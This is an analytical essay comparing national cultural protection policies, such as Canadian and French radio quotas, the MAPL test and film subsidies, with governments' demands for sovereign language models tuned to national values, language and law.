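# What national cultural protection policy predicts about demands for sovereign value-tuned AI

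## What cultural protection and value-tuned AI are

Cultural protection policy is the body of laws, levies, subsidies and trade terms that states use to keep their own culture or language produced, visible and used. Canadian radio is a standard example. At least 35% of the popular music that a commercial station plays each week must be Canadian, as the regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), explains in *Canadian content requirements for music on Canadian radio*. Some governments now want artificial intelligence to be national in a comparable way. In *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, Japan's Digital Agency, which runs an AI service for civil servants, calls it essential to use language models from Japanese developers that suit Japanese vocabulary, expressions and "cultural values". (A language model is the kind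 of program behind ChatGPT: it learns from huge quantities of text to write text of its own.)

In both cases, foreign companies supply much of a medium, a government worries about the effect on national culture, and officials respond by favouring local suppliers. But a song is finished before a station plays it, while a language model writes a new answer for every user, and many of its answers contain judgements, such as whether a grown son owes his parents money or which country an island belongs to. States have protected songs and films for decades and have only just begun to do the same with models. What cultural protection policy predicts about demands for sovereign AI depends on how similar the two are.

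### The instruments of cultural protection

A quota reserves a minimum share of airtime, cinema screens or a catalogue for national work, so it needs a definition of "national". Canada uses a rule of origin, which bases a work's nationality on who made it and where, regardless of its content. A recording generally has to meet two of the four conditions listed in the CRTC's *Industry Discussions on Canadian Content Definitions for the Audio Sector*: a Canadian composed all the music, a Canadian wrote all the lyrics, a Canadian is the main performer, or the recording captures a live performance in Canada. A song about Tennessee therefore counts when a Canadian writes and sings it.

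Origin is a matter of record, so a station can look it up. In October 2026 the CRTC released a free database to help stations find music that counts toward the requirement. Broadcasters had been hoping for bigger changes. In *What's the CRTC even doing?*, the radio commentator James Cridland (2026) collects several complaints, including one from a company president who said, a year after a hearing on reform, that "absolutely nothing has happened."

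Quotas are awkward to apply to streaming services, which have no weekly schedule to fill. Regulators have therefore turned to discoverability rules, which require platforms to make national content easy to find. In May, the CRTC (2026) issued a policy on the discoverability of Canadian and Indigenous content.

With public funding, a state pays for national cultural work itself or makes the industry pay. Under a May 2026 decision, streaming services in Canada must give 2% of their yearly broadcasting revenue to the Canada Media Fund, which finances Canadian productions.

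Language laws require the national language in settings such as schools, shop signs or contracts. France's Toubon law of 1994 requires French in advertising and product instructions. Such a law protects the language regardless of who uses it, so a foreign company can comply by translating.

A cultural exception is a term in a trade agreement, or a refusal to make trade commitments, that leaves a state free to favour its own culture. It protects the other instruments from challenge abroad. Governments often disagree about these exceptions. *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting regulator, was going ahead with streaming rules that the United States opposed in trade talks.

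### Where a model's values come from

Values enter a language model at four places, and a government's power differs greatly from one to another. The model doesn't store these values as a list that someone could look up.

A new model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of writing, and it picks up what the writers took for granted without anyone adding opinions on purpose. A model trained on a million advice columns from one country will tend to give that country's advice about weddings, debt and ageing parents. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes supposedly global datasets as often mostly Western and English-language, and reports growing concern about an "AI monoculture" as a result.

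Post-training follows this first pass and sets how the model behaves and what it refuses. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or have people or other models grade its attempts, and then adjust its parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to make preferred answers more likely. Someone has to decide which answers are preferred. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its decisions in a document called the Model Spec, which it describes as a shared framework for training and evaluation.

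An operator, the company or ministry that offers a chatbot to the public, can also place standing instructions ahead of every conversation. Users normally do not see them. The operator might instruct the model to use formal Korean or to avoid discussing an election. These instructions do not change the model's parameters.

An output filter is separate software that checks a model's draft answer and blocks or replaces it. It is good at removing content but poor at changing how the model reasons about, for example, a family quarrel, because it acts only after the model has reasoned.

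Value tuning means shaping which judgements a model expresses by any of these routes: training data, post-training, instructions or filters.

A state with no model of its own can get filters and instructions by passing a law or signing a contract, and a supplier can apply them quickly. But they leave the underlying model unchanged, and users find ways around them. Officials seem to know this. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes a Russian plan for checking models in which laboratories would try to bypass the models' safeguards.

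Post-training costs more and requires access to the parameters. One way to get that access is to start from a model with open weights, meaning published parameters that others can run and modify. The model that another developer adapts is called a base model. Kuteynikov and Popovets note that Yandex, a Russian technology company, used the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model, to build YandexGPT 5 Pro. The alternative is to persuade the supplier to do the post-training. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* reports that OpenAI is using post-training to fit ChatGPT to the United Arab Emirates' local dialect, law and social values.

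Few countries can train a leading model from scratch. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes the number that can as "small" and recommends adapting an existing model, a service OpenAI sells. Sources with less of a commercial stake also consider training one difficult. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the United States controls 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries combined.

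One cheap way for a state to influence the training text is to publish more of it. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reports that Russia's 2026 law gives developers access to state data for training. A national library could also release its archives to everyone. But no government can determine how much its archives will influence a foreign model that has also learned from most of the English-language web.

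### Four demands under one name

Sovereign AI is AI infrastructure, data or models that a government backs to depend less on foreign suppliers. A national model is a language model built or adapted with state backing for one country or region. Neither definition includes values, and much of what governments ask for in the name of sovereignty has little to do with them. Tanner and colleagues list four motives: security, economic gain, a fit with local language, law and norms, and influence over international rules. The third motive combines several aims, so it helps to separate four demands when comparing them with cultural policy.

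One kind of demand for sovereign AI is for control of hardware and data. A government may fear that a foreign supplier will cut off service, or that a foreign court will order it to hand over citizens' records. Domestic data centres address these fears regardless of the values the chatbot expresses. South Korea's plan for a free chatbot mostly reflects this kind of demand. The Star's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026) reports that nearly 23 million of the country's 51 million people used ChatGPT in February, and explains AI sovereignty as a matter of security, privacy and business interests.

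Competence in a language is a separate demand. Singapore's MERaLiON, a model for Southeast Asia, covers Malay, Vietnamese, Thai, Tamil, Indonesian and Chinese dialects, and the OECD's entry on *MERaLiON* (2026) puts its intended reach at about 450 million speakers. Developers can measure progress in language competence with ordinary tests of comprehension and translation.

A model can be fluent in a language but lack information about the people who speak it, so some governments ask for cultural knowledge as well. A Japanese research institute, NICT, and the company Preferred Networks planned a model that would give highly reliable answers about Japan's culture, customs and systems, according to Asia News Network's *Japan to develop domestic AI model with government support*. Such answers can be right or wrong, and a foreign company with good enough sources could supply them too.

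The last of the four demands, and the only one for value tuning, is that AI agree with national values. Singapore's SEA-LION project aims in part to avoid a "West Coast American bias", Tanner and colleagues report, and Taiwan built its TAIDE model partly to counter Chinese models that must follow "core socialist" values.

A Korean complaint shows the difference between knowledge and agreement. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, stated that Japan and South Korea dispute the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this conflicted with Seoul's position and spurred efforts to build Korean models. The critics wanted the model to take a side, and more facts would not have met that demand. A model trained on every treaty and map that bears on the islets could still call them disputed, because Japan does dispute them.

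Official statements often don't separate these demands, and the tests that follow may measure only some of them. Japan's Digital Agency names cultural values among its reasons for preferring domestic models. In its trial, however, civil servants see answers from different models without being told which is which, and pick the one they prefer. The stated criteria are usefulness, reliability and cost-effectiveness. An official might well prefer an answer because it fits Japanese values, but the result would be the same if the answer had better grammar. The trial matters because the agency plans to buy the best domestic models from fiscal year 2027, according to its notice on their selection (Digital Agency, 2026).

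"National values" are also hard to define, because people within a country disagree about values. According to Bernama, the national news agency, Malaysia's Digital Ministry has spoken of ethical AI "grounded in Malaysian values" and said it would work with the department for Islamic affairs to review a proposal for an Islamic AI system. More than a third of Malaysians are not Muslim. Pluralistic alignment starts from such disagreement and aims to design AI that serves people whose values differ, instead of giving it one set of values.

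A nation's values are not the same as its rulers' wishes. According to eWeek, a person involved in the Emirati project told the news site Semafor that a key goal was for the chatbot to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". This is one anonymous remark, and OpenAI's published policy allows localization to change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If the remark is accurate, the goal it describes is close to state capture of model values, in which the government of the day controls a model's judgements for its own ends and without independent checks.

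Some limits are meant to apply in every country. OpenAI's policy rules out any local version that would enable mass surveillance or weapons of mass destruction. A limit like this becomes a safety norm when developers and governments share it. Safety norms are shared expectations about testing models or limiting serious harm from them, whatever the user's culture.

### Forecasting from past policy

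A forecast from analogy begins with a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one in the ways that matter. Here, the cases are times when foreign films, broadcasts, music or languages seemed likely to crowd out a country's own. The class should include states that did nothing, because counting only states that protected their culture would make protection look inevitable.

Each instrument supports a testable prediction. Quotas suggest that governments will define a national model by who made it and where, and will seldom examine its output. South Korea's tender for its free chatbot fits this prediction because it requires 50% domestic models, according to Stan (2026), in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*. Russia's law fits only in part, because it requires conformity with "traditional" values as well as a Russian developer. The history of public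 funding suggests that states will pay for national models and find it easier to get them built than used, which usage figures can confirm or refute. Language laws suggest that governments will require AI services to work in the national language, probably before they impose any requirement about values. If trade exceptions are a guide, countries whose companies lose business will object when other governments favour national models.

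A successful match calls for some caution because anyone who draws up such predictions in late 2026 already knows much of what governments did in 2025 and 2026. The past cases are also not fully independent. States copy one another's laws, so a dozen similar quotas may reflect only a few separate decisions.

The choice of reference class matters too. Yew and colleagues compare sovereign AI with oil in the twentieth-century Middle East, where American and British companies held exclusive rights to land that was nominally under local rule. The comparison draws attention to how much control the companies now selling "sovereign" AI keep. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that it is imperfect, because the oil companies came to obtain a resource from the host country, while AI companies come to offer one.

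The comparison with culture also does not hold in some respects, and its predictions are weaker there. A regulator can count the Canadian songs in a week of radio, but there is no agreed way to count the national values in a billion private conversations. Broadcasting quotas put national works alongside foreign ones, while value tuning changes the answers themselves. People also use language models to do their jobs, so a weak national model could slow down a whole economy, which is a much greater harm than a dull national film does. CSET observes that for countries behind the leaders, the wish to adopt AI quickly can outweigh the wish for sovereignty.

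For these reasons, the analogy is more useful for predicting governments' motives and policy tools than for predicting effects. Ministers give similar reasons for protecting films and for funding models, and they use the same quotas, subsidies and procurement rules, but the effects depend on the audience and the technology. A 35% quota changes what radio listeners hear because a station has limited airtime. A rule about which models go into a public chatbot has much less effect on people who can open ChatGPT instead.

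## Why some states protect culture and others do not

A studio pays once for a film's script, actors and sets, and can then show it to another million people for almost nothing. A producer with a large home audience can spread that initial cost over more people and so afford to spend more. The size of the home audience therefore explains part of why some states protect their culture more than others. The rest depends on who inside the country wants protection and whether they can get it.

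### Market size and the cultural discount

*Trade, Endogenous Quality, and Welfare in Motion Pictures* (Ferreira, Petrin and Waldfogel, 2012) reports that in 2007 the average American film cost $31 million to make, the average British film $12.8 million and the average French film $7.2 million. Using audience data for 6,672 films in 14 countries, it finds that films with bigger budgets tended to have greater appeal. A good idea for a film might attract both money and viewers, which would exaggerate the effect of spending. The paper therefore also estimates the link using only budget differences that traced back to a studio's revenue and spending the year before, and the result hardly changes. Bakker's *Sunk costs and the dynamics of creative industries* describes "quality races", in which rival producers push one another to spend more, and finds that these races concentrated the film and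 music industries in fewer companies.

The large producer's main disadvantage is what Hoskins and Mirus (1988), in *Reasons for the US dominance of the international trade in television programmes*, called the cultural discount. A programme loses some of its appeal abroad because viewers find it harder to identify with its style, beliefs, history and manners, and must put up with dubbing or subtitles. Jones's *The box office performance of European films in the UK* reports that European films made up 17.4% of British cinema releases from 2002 to 2014 but took only 1.8% of the box office. Jones also blames weak production and distribution, so the gap probably overstates the discount.

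An example with invented numbers shows when a big budget outweighs the discount. Suppose a large country has 300 million people, a small one has 10 million, and a producer can earn back 50 cents per inhabitant at home. A producer can then spend $150 million on a film in the large country and $5 million in the small one. Suppose also that each doubling of the budget adds 10% to a film's appeal, and that viewers in the small country find anything foreign 30% less appealing.

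The foreign budget is 30 times the local one, or about 4.9 doublings, so the foreign film is 1.1^4.9, or about 1.6, times as appealing as the local film before the discount. After the discount, it is 1.6 × 0.7, or about 1.12, times as appealing, so viewers in the small country still prefer it. In general, viewers prefer the foreign film when 0.7 × 1.1^n is greater than 1, where n is the number of doublings. This happens once the foreign budget is about 13 times the local one, which is the case in any country with fewer than about 22 million people. In a country of 60 million, viewers prefer the local film because the foreign film is only 0.87 times as appealing.

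The result depends heavily on how much spending increases appeal. The country of 10 million would also keep its audience if each doubling of spending added less than about 7.5% to appeal, instead of 10%.

On the same numbers, the small country's film would need a budget of about $11.2 million to draw level, so the state would have to add $6.2 million, or 62 cents per inhabitant. A country of one million people would have to add about $10.70 per inhabitant. The smallest countries face the strongest competition and would also pay the most per head to match it. In the data from *Cross-border circulation of films and cultural diversity in the EU* (Alaveras, Gomez-Herrera and Martens, 2018), only three films from Cyprus reached cinemas in the European Union between 1996 and 2014, compared with 2,801 from France.

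The pattern holds up fairly well, although real audiences don't all choose the same film. Alaveras and colleagues found that a film's budget, its success at home and the cultural distance between two countries all affected whether it was exported, and that large countries exported relatively more of their films. American films, however, were less likely to reach foreign cinemas than their success at home would suggest.

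Market size may not fully explain American dominance in film. Rauch and Trindade (2004), in *Neckties in the Tropics*, put the median American share of the box office in five large European and Asian countries at 63% in 2002, and doubted that market size alone could explain it. They add that people like to talk about the films they see, so a person gains more from watching American films when more of their friends watch them too.

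### Whether protection is justified

A large foreign share of the box office doesn't by itself justify protection. Viewers chose those films, and economists usually presume that people are better off with what they choose. Defenders of protection have to show that these choices leave out something valuable.

Ticket prices may not reflect how much people value a film. Suppose that 400,000 people would each pay $20 to see a local film that costs $6 million to make, but every cinema ticket costs $10. The film is worth $8 million to its audience but can earn only $4 million, so nobody makes it. A blockbuster that everyone values at about $10 can earn roughly what it is worth to its audience. *On the protection of cultural goods* (Francois and van Ypersele, 2002) uses differences of this kind to show that limits on cultural trade can raise welfare in both the importing and the exporting country.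 The exporter can gain because blockbusters crowd out its own small films as well. The proof depends on certain conditions, and a government would have to know its citizens' tastes unusually well to tell whether those conditions hold. A subsidy could also get the local film made, without keeping any other film out.

Rauch and Trindade point out that films can benefit other film makers. George Lucas, for example, borrowed heavily from the Japanese director Akira Kurosawa for *Star Wars*. Ideas in past films are a public good, meaning anyone can use them without paying or using them up. If Japanese cinema had died out in the 1940s, *Star Wars* audiences would have lost a benefit that Japanese ticket prices did not reflect.

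But Rauch and Trindade expect protection to produce mostly imitation. Clothing industries that grew up behind trade barriers around the world made largely Western clothing, so office workers in the tropics wear neckties. Argentina's heavy film subsidies in the 1990s produced *Comodines*, a hit that its promoters billed as the first Hollywood-style movie in Spanish. Rauch and Trindade would replace import limits with subsidies for distinctive work, and would have the larger country help pay for them, since its film makers use the ideas in that work.

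The argument for protecting a language concerns future generations. In *The Politics of Recognition*, the philosopher Charles Taylor holds that other people's recognition partly shapes a person's identity. He has also defended Quebec's aim of making sure that later generations still speak French. One family that switches to English for better jobs does French little harm, but if most families switch, those that wanted to keep French have few people left to speak it with.

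Appiah (2006) starts from the individual instead. He argues in *The Case for Contamination* that human variety matters because people are entitled to options, and that a society must not force its children to stay in the name of an authentic culture. The writer Arlene Goldbard (2006) accepted the point about individual liberty but objected that Appiah had built an entire cultural policy on it. Her objection is fair for languages, because people can choose to live in French only as long as enough others do too.

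Critics of protection also ask who profits from it. Hoskins and Mirus observed that artistic communities, which often express the worry about culture most articulately, invariably stand to gain from the policies they recommend. That is a good reason to check their claims but not to dismiss them, because a policy can benefit its advocates and still be needed, as public spending on medicine benefits doctors.

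The economist Tyler Cowen is more concerned with lost choice. In *The Fate of Culture*, he gives the example of the Canadian government, which discouraged the American bookshop chain Borders from entering the country for fear that it would stock too little Canadian literature. As The Hedgehog Review (2003) explains, he distinguishes diversity within a society from diversity across societies. Trade makes countries more alike but gives people in each country more to choose from.

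However, how much protection limits choice depends on the instrument. Keeping out a bookshop reduces readers' options, while a film subsidy adds to viewers' options. Ferreira and colleagues simulated the end of European film subsidies and found that European viewers would be worse off. Viewers elsewhere would also be slightly worse off, because American studios would respond to lower European spending by cutting their own.

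Officials who award subsidies still have to decide which films deserve them, and their tastes may be unusual. Appiah complains that talk of authenticity amounts to telling other people what they ought to value in their own traditions. In the 1980s Argentina used taxpayers' money to fund films chosen with foreign festival audiences in mind. Rauch and Trindade respond that such films spread the most new ideas to other film makers, but they concede that the policy could not last as long as the taxpayers funding it were not the main beneficiaries.

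### Which states protect most

A state protects its culture only when someone wants protection and is able to get it, so the smallest countries, which need protection most, are not the ones that protect the most. The arguments above suggest four conditions that make protection more likely: a large neighbour that shares the language, well-organised domestic producers, a minority language under threat, and a government that already controls the media.

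English-speaking Canada meets the first condition almost perfectly. Craig, Greene and Douglas (2005) found that American films do better in countries that are culturally closer to the United States, and few countries are closer than Canada. The discount therefore gives Canadian producers little protection, and in the late 1990s 96% of the films on Canadian screens were foreign. In Quebec, by contrast, the French language protects local television and music from American competition. But French speakers are a small minority in North America, so Quebec puts much of its effort into protecting the language itself.

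France has no large French-speaking neighbour and French is in no danger there, but the country has a well-organised film industry and a state that has long treated culture as its responsibility. The state financed just under half of French film investment in 2004. South Korea also lacks a large neighbour that shares its language, and its film makers campaigned for years to keep a quota for Korean films in cinemas. But the government also kept out most Japanese popular culture until 1998, long after Japanese colonial rule had ended, and producers' interests don't fully explain that. A history of foreign rule is probably a fifth condition.

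Around 2010, China admitted only 20 foreign films a year on terms that gave the foreign studio a share of ticket sales, and censors screened their content. Control of the media explains this much better than market size does. China's market is large enough to support expensive domestic films, so the example with invented numbers would predict little protection.

Britain is a difficult case to explain. It shares a language with the United States, as Canada does, yet the state supplied only 10% of British film investment in 2004. Britain does protect broadcasting, through the licence fee that funds the BBC. The most likely reason for the low film support is that a shared language also opens the larger market to the smaller country's producers. British films earned 85% of their box office abroad in 2008, according to Ferreira and colleagues, and an industry that depends on exports has little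 reason to ask for trade barriers.

Six cases are too few to show exactly how much each of at least four conditions matters. Organised producers and control of the media seem to predict protection better than a shared language does.

### What governments say they want from AI

Among the many governments that have published their reasons for wanting sovereign AI, the strongest protectors of culture are often not the ones that talk most about values. Chatham House, a London research institute, compared national strategies and placed the European Union, Sweden, Spain and Indonesia among those that stress culture, language or values. The EU's 2025 action plan promotes democratic values and cultural diversity. Spain's Alia models cover Catalan, Valencian, Galician and Basque, and the developers of Indonesia's Sahabat-AI describe it as "built by Indonesians for Indonesians".

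Canada has radio quotas, but it presents AI mainly in terms of computing power and economic growth. Germany, Japan and Vietnam also put growth first. The United States, China, Britain and Israel stress security, and Britain promises in its defence review to innovate "at a wartime pace". South Korea wants autonomy, and its lead strategist has spoken of freedom from the "neo-imperialism" of the American and Chinese technology race. France's main motive, according to CSET, is technological sovereignty, meaning control over data and infrastructure.

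Analysts disagree about how common the cultural motive is. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) found that protecting and promoting national languages was the most common stated goal of governments' model projects, and that very few governments building AI infrastructure mentioned security. Chatham House, however, calls security a pressing reason for most countries. The findings differ partly because Chavez examined particular models and computing projects, while Chatham House examined whole strategies, including defence. Governments seem to cite culture when they build models and security when they plan everything else. *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) instead divides the motives by region: personal data in Europe, local industry in the Middle East and much of Asia, and fear of being cut off in smaller economies.

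Collective statements give values more prominence. In February 2026, delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration in Bangkok that links national control of models to a nation's "languages, cultures, and values", according to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*. The declaration did not commit anyone to a budget, so it is weaker evidence of priorities than a funded project.

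Two of the conditions under which states protect culture also apply well to AI. Countries with several languages, or with languages few people speak, ask for models that work in those languages, as Spain and Indonesia do. This is mostly a demand for competence, which a foreign supplier could meet. Governments that control their media are more likely to care about a model's judgements. Chatham House notes that non-democracies worry about the content foreign models will produce and how it could affect the stability of their regimes.

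A shared language predicts a demand for value tuning only when the neighbour is also a rival. Canada shares English with the United States but asks for computing power rather than value tuning. Taiwan shares Mandarin with China, which claims the island, and Taiwan built TAIDE partly to counter Chinese chatbots. In 2023, Taiwan's national academy found that a separate model gave China's date, 1 October, when asked for the date of National Day. Chavez thinks that training data from China probably contributed to such mistakes. A Danish model would be unlikely to learn another country's national day this way, because few other countries write in Danish.

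### Culture as a label for industrial policy

A sceptic could say that states invoke culture to justify giving money to local companies. Hoskins and Mirus had a similar suspicion about television, and some of the evidence on AI supports the sceptic. At a summit in November 2025, President Macron called for a European preference in public procurement. The argument CSET quotes is that China has "a Chinese exclusivity" and the United States has a preference for its own suppliers, while Europe has neither. That argument is about competitors' trade practices and would apply equally to goods with no cultural significance.

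The two explanations predict different behaviour. A government that mainly wants to support its industry should insist on a local developer and care little about the model's answers, while one that mainly cares about culture should accept a foreign developer if the answers are right. South Korea's requirement of 50% domestic models for its free chatbot looks like industrial support. The Emirati arrangement with OpenAI looks more like cultural protection, since an American company is adapting its own product to local language and values. In September 2026 Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, presented an Arabic model developed by the Chinese company MiniMax. This case is mixed because Humain is also a commercial venture, but Saudi Arabia didn't insist on a local developer.

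Taiwan is the hardest case to explain as industrial policy. Its TAIDE project started with $7.4 million and used open models from the American company Meta. That is too little money to build an industry, but enough for a model that can answer questions about Taiwan's history.

The sceptic also has to explain why governments would disguise economic aims as cultural ones, when Canada, Germany, Japan and Vietnam say openly that they want growth. Industrial policy is therefore a good explanation for sovereign AI as a whole, and for preferences for local suppliers in particular, but it explains much less about the smaller set of governments that want to change a model's judgements.

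### Where AI differs from film

Like a film, a language model costs far more to make than to copy, although serving each additional user takes some computing power. The bigger difference is that one model can work in many languages, while a studio has to choose whether its hero speaks English or Thai. According to Fulcrum, SEA-LION's developers train an existing model further on text in 13 regional languages and then adjust it for the region. Other developers can build on the result, as Sahabat-AI's did.

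Evidence from television suggests that language accounts for a good part of the cultural discount. *The Importance of Cultural Proximity in the Success of Turkish Dramas* (Berg, 2017) examines why Turkish serials became popular with Arab viewers. The first great success, *Noor*, drew more than 80 million viewers after MBC dubbed it into everyday Syrian Arabic, whereas earlier Mexican serials dubbed into formal Arabic had been poorly received. But one Lebanese student found it strange to watch Korean actors speak Arabic, so good dubbing doesn't remove the whole discount. Berg's evidence comes from students at American universities in Qatar, who may be more used to foreign programmes than most viewers. Fluent language may reduce the discount even more for a chatbot, which has no actors on screen.

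If the discount in the invented example fell from 30% to 10%, a foreign producer would need only about twice the local budget to win. The population below which a country loses its home audience would then rise from 22 million to about 140 million. By this reasoning, AI should put many more countries under pressure than film did.

Adapting an existing model also makes it cheaper for a country to respond. Gordon reports that the Hong Kong company Votee says it trained its Cantonese model for around $250,000, while the leading American developers spend tens of billions of dollars. A small country can build on a model that someone else paid to develop, but no film maker could do the same with a Hollywood blockbuster. Whether this helps local or foreign developers depends on who does the adapting. If OpenAI makes ChatGPT fluent in the local dialect, a national model loses its main advantage.

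The discount measures what users dislike, but a government may object to things that users don't mind. A student in Seoul can find GPT-4 good at chemistry homework and never ask it about Dokdo. As foreign models become more fluent, a larger share of the remaining complaints is likely to come from officials. Government control of the media should therefore predict demands for value tuning better than market size does.

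## Broadcast quotas and the definition of national content

To run a quota, a government has to define what counts as national work, set the required share, decide which hours or catalogue the share covers, check compliance and penalise anyone who falls short. For AI, the definition matters most. The other choices help explain why a station can meet a quota while its listeners notice little difference.

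### How a quota works

Canada imposed its first content requirements in 1971, on AM radio, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Canada's Online Streaming Act* (2026). The European Union adopted a television rule in 1989 and added one for on-demand services in 2018. France passed its radio quota in 1994, and South Korea has had a cinema quota since the 1960s.

| Quota | What counts as national | Share | What the share covers |
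|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian radio | Songs that pass a test of who made them and where | 35% | A commercial station's popular music each week |
| French radio | Songs in French or a regional language of France | Usually 40%, half of it from new artists or new releases | Songs in the main listening hours |
| EU television | Works made mainly by European authors, workers and producers | More than half, "where practicable" | Airtime, leaving out news, sport, games and advertising |
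| EU on-demand services | The same | 30% | Titles in the catalogue |
| South Korean cinemas | Korean films | 73 days a year (146 until July 2006) | Each screen |

No formula determines the right share. In Canada, radio companies argue from how much Canadian music people want to hear, while musicians argue from how much is available. In its final comments to the regulator, the Canadian Association of Broadcasters (CAB, 2025) put the "natural level of consumption" of Canadian music at about 10% and asked for a quota of 25%. It also wanted the quota for French songs on French-language stations cut from 65% to 40%. The Indigenous Music Office wanted a new quota for Indigenous music to start at 5% instead of rising gradually from 3%. Its witness argued that Indigenous artists now make enough good music to fill it (CRTC, *Transcription, Audience du 25 septembre 2025*, 2025).

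The hours a quota covers matter because stations can play national songs when few people are listening. Wikipedia's article *Canadian content* describes stations that put their Canadian music in special blocks in the early morning or after midnight. Suppose a station plays 15 songs an hour around the clock, or 2,520 a week. It needs 882 Canadian songs to reach 35%. If it plays only Canadian music from midnight to 6 am, it gets 630 of them. It then needs just 252 among the other 1,890 songs, or two an hour. Daytime listeners would hear about 13% Canadian music, even though the station meets the quota. Canada closed much of this gap with a separate 35% requirement for weekdays between 6 am and 6 pm.

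A station can also play a few national hits over and over to meet a quota. The French parliament limited this in 2016. If a station's ten most-played French-language songs make up more than half of its French-language plays, the plays beyond half don't count toward the quota. For example, a station that plays 1,000 songs, 400 of them in French, would seem to reach 40%. But if ten songs supply 280 of those 400 plays, 80 don't count and the share falls to 32%. Broadcasters objected that record companies released too few new songs in French to fill the quota any other way.

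Checking compliance with a quota requires knowing which songs qualify. In Canada that information was spread across several industry sources until the CRTC released its database, 55 years after the first quota.

How severely a regulator can penalise missed quotas depends on what it can take away. Canadian stations used to apply for a new licence every few years, and the CRTC could ask about missed quotas each time. Fasken's *Canadian broadcasting regulation in 2025 and implications for the year ahead* (2026) reports that the regulator has replaced those renewals with open-ended licences and ongoing audits. In August, the CRTC (2026) gave many existing stations licences with no end date. Ongoing audits may catch a breach sooner, but a station no longer faces a fixed date on which it could lose its licence.

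### What a points test certifies

Canada's test for whether a song counts as Canadian is called MAPL, for music, artist, performance and lyrics. A song generally needs to meet two of the four criteria.

Neil Young's "Southern Man" (1970) condemns racism in the American South. It gets three points because Young, a Canadian, wrote the music and lyrics and sang it. It misses the performance point because he recorded it in California. "Blame Canada", from the 1999 *South Park* film, names the country in its title and chorus but gets no points, because Americans wrote and recorded it. "(Everything I Do) I Do It for You" (1991), by the Canadian singer Bryan Adams, is one of the biggest hits a Canadian has ever had. It gets only the artist point, because Adams wrote it with two foreigners and recorded it in London. On these scores, Canadian stations can count "Southern Man" towards their quotas,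 but not the other two songs.

A public quarrel over Adams's recordings led the CRTC to add a special case. According to the regulator's *The MAPL system*, a song recorded after 1 September 1991 can qualify with only the artist or production point if a Canadian gets at least half the credit for both music and lyrics. The definition of a Canadian is also fairly loose, and includes someone who moved to Montreal six months before writing a song.

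The CRTC calls the system "very simple for the industry to implement and regulate", and simplicity is much of its appeal. An official needs names, addresses and a recording location, and never has to decide whether a song sounds Canadian. But the test leaves out people most Canadians would include. At a hearing transcribed in the CRTC's *Transcription, Audience du 26 septembre 2025* (2025), a witness named the pop star Tate McRae and the producer Boi-1da as Canadian successes and said that not all such stories would fit the present definition or the proposed one. The proposed definition would drop the performance point. SOCAN, which represents songwriters, supports the change, according to SOCAN Magazine, but the CRTC had still not decided in February 2026.

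France's quota depends on a song's language instead of its maker's nationality. Language seems closer to the content, but the quota doesn't depend on the song's message either. A song in French by the Belgian singer Stromae counts towards the quota, while "Get Lucky" by the Parisian duo Daft Punk doesn't, because its lyrics are in English.

For television drama, Canada uses a longer list of jobs. In November 2025 the CRTC (2025) adopted a policy that takes effect once new regulations are in force. It requires a production to earn 60% of the points available to it, or 80% in some cases, depending on how much of the copyright Canadians own. In the policy's example, a production has a director and a screenwriter, worth two points each, and two lead performers, a director of photography, a composer and a picture editor, worth one each, for a total of nine possible points. If only the director,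 the screenwriter and the first lead are Canadian, the production gets five out of nine, or 55.6%, and fails. If the producers also hire a Canadian composer, it gets six out of nine, or 66.7%, and passes, even though the script is the same.

Content does count in one part of the policy, which offers a bonus point for Canadian characters and settings. The point adds to a production's points earned but not to the points possible, so it could replace the composer's point in the example. To get it, a production must have only identifiably Canadian lead characters, feature them as Canadians in its synopsis, and set its whole story in a named Canadian location. A series set in Winnipeg can qualify whether it portrays the city favorably or unfavorably.

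The history of the bonus point helps explain why regulators prefer to judge content by its origin. The CRTC at first wanted no cultural elements in the test. Several participants in the consultation called such elements subjective, and one group of producers cited an earlier report's remark that "there are many ways of being Canadian". A union of stage and film workers replied that other countries use cultural criteria that are easy to verify, such as where the story takes place. The CRTC accepted that argument but made the point optional and wrote conditions that an official can check from the credits and the synopsis.

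In the same policy, the CRTC takes the view that humans should fill the jobs that earn points, although they may use AI as a tool. A script by a language model would therefore earn no screenwriting points, even if a Canadian company had trained the model only on Canadian novels. A trade association for technology companies had argued that determining the nationality of AI output is impractical, while a group of independent broadcasters wanted such material to qualify if the person using the tool was Canadian. The CRTC instead looks at whether people held creative control. Its stated aim is to support economic opportunities and pay for Canadian creators, which has little to do with what the AI might write.

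### Effects on airtime, production and audiences

Quotas most clearly affect airtime. If the broadcasters' estimate is right, Canadian stations play Canadian songs at more than three times the rate at which people choose them. The association wants a lower quota, so it has an interest in a low estimate of how often people choose Canadian songs, and the figure also depends on whom the definition of Canadian content leaves out. Even so, a gap of 25 percentage points would be hard to explain without the quota.

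The same figure is discouraging for anyone who hoped a quota would change people's taste. After more than fifty years of hearing Canadian songs on the radio, listeners still choose something else about nine times out of ten. This doesn't prove the quota had no effect, since the share might have been even lower without it. But listeners can now easily avoid the quota by streaming. Cridland thinks the 35% rule made sense in 1978, when the alternative to radio was a cassette from the petrol station, and notes that Spotify and Apple Music have no such target.

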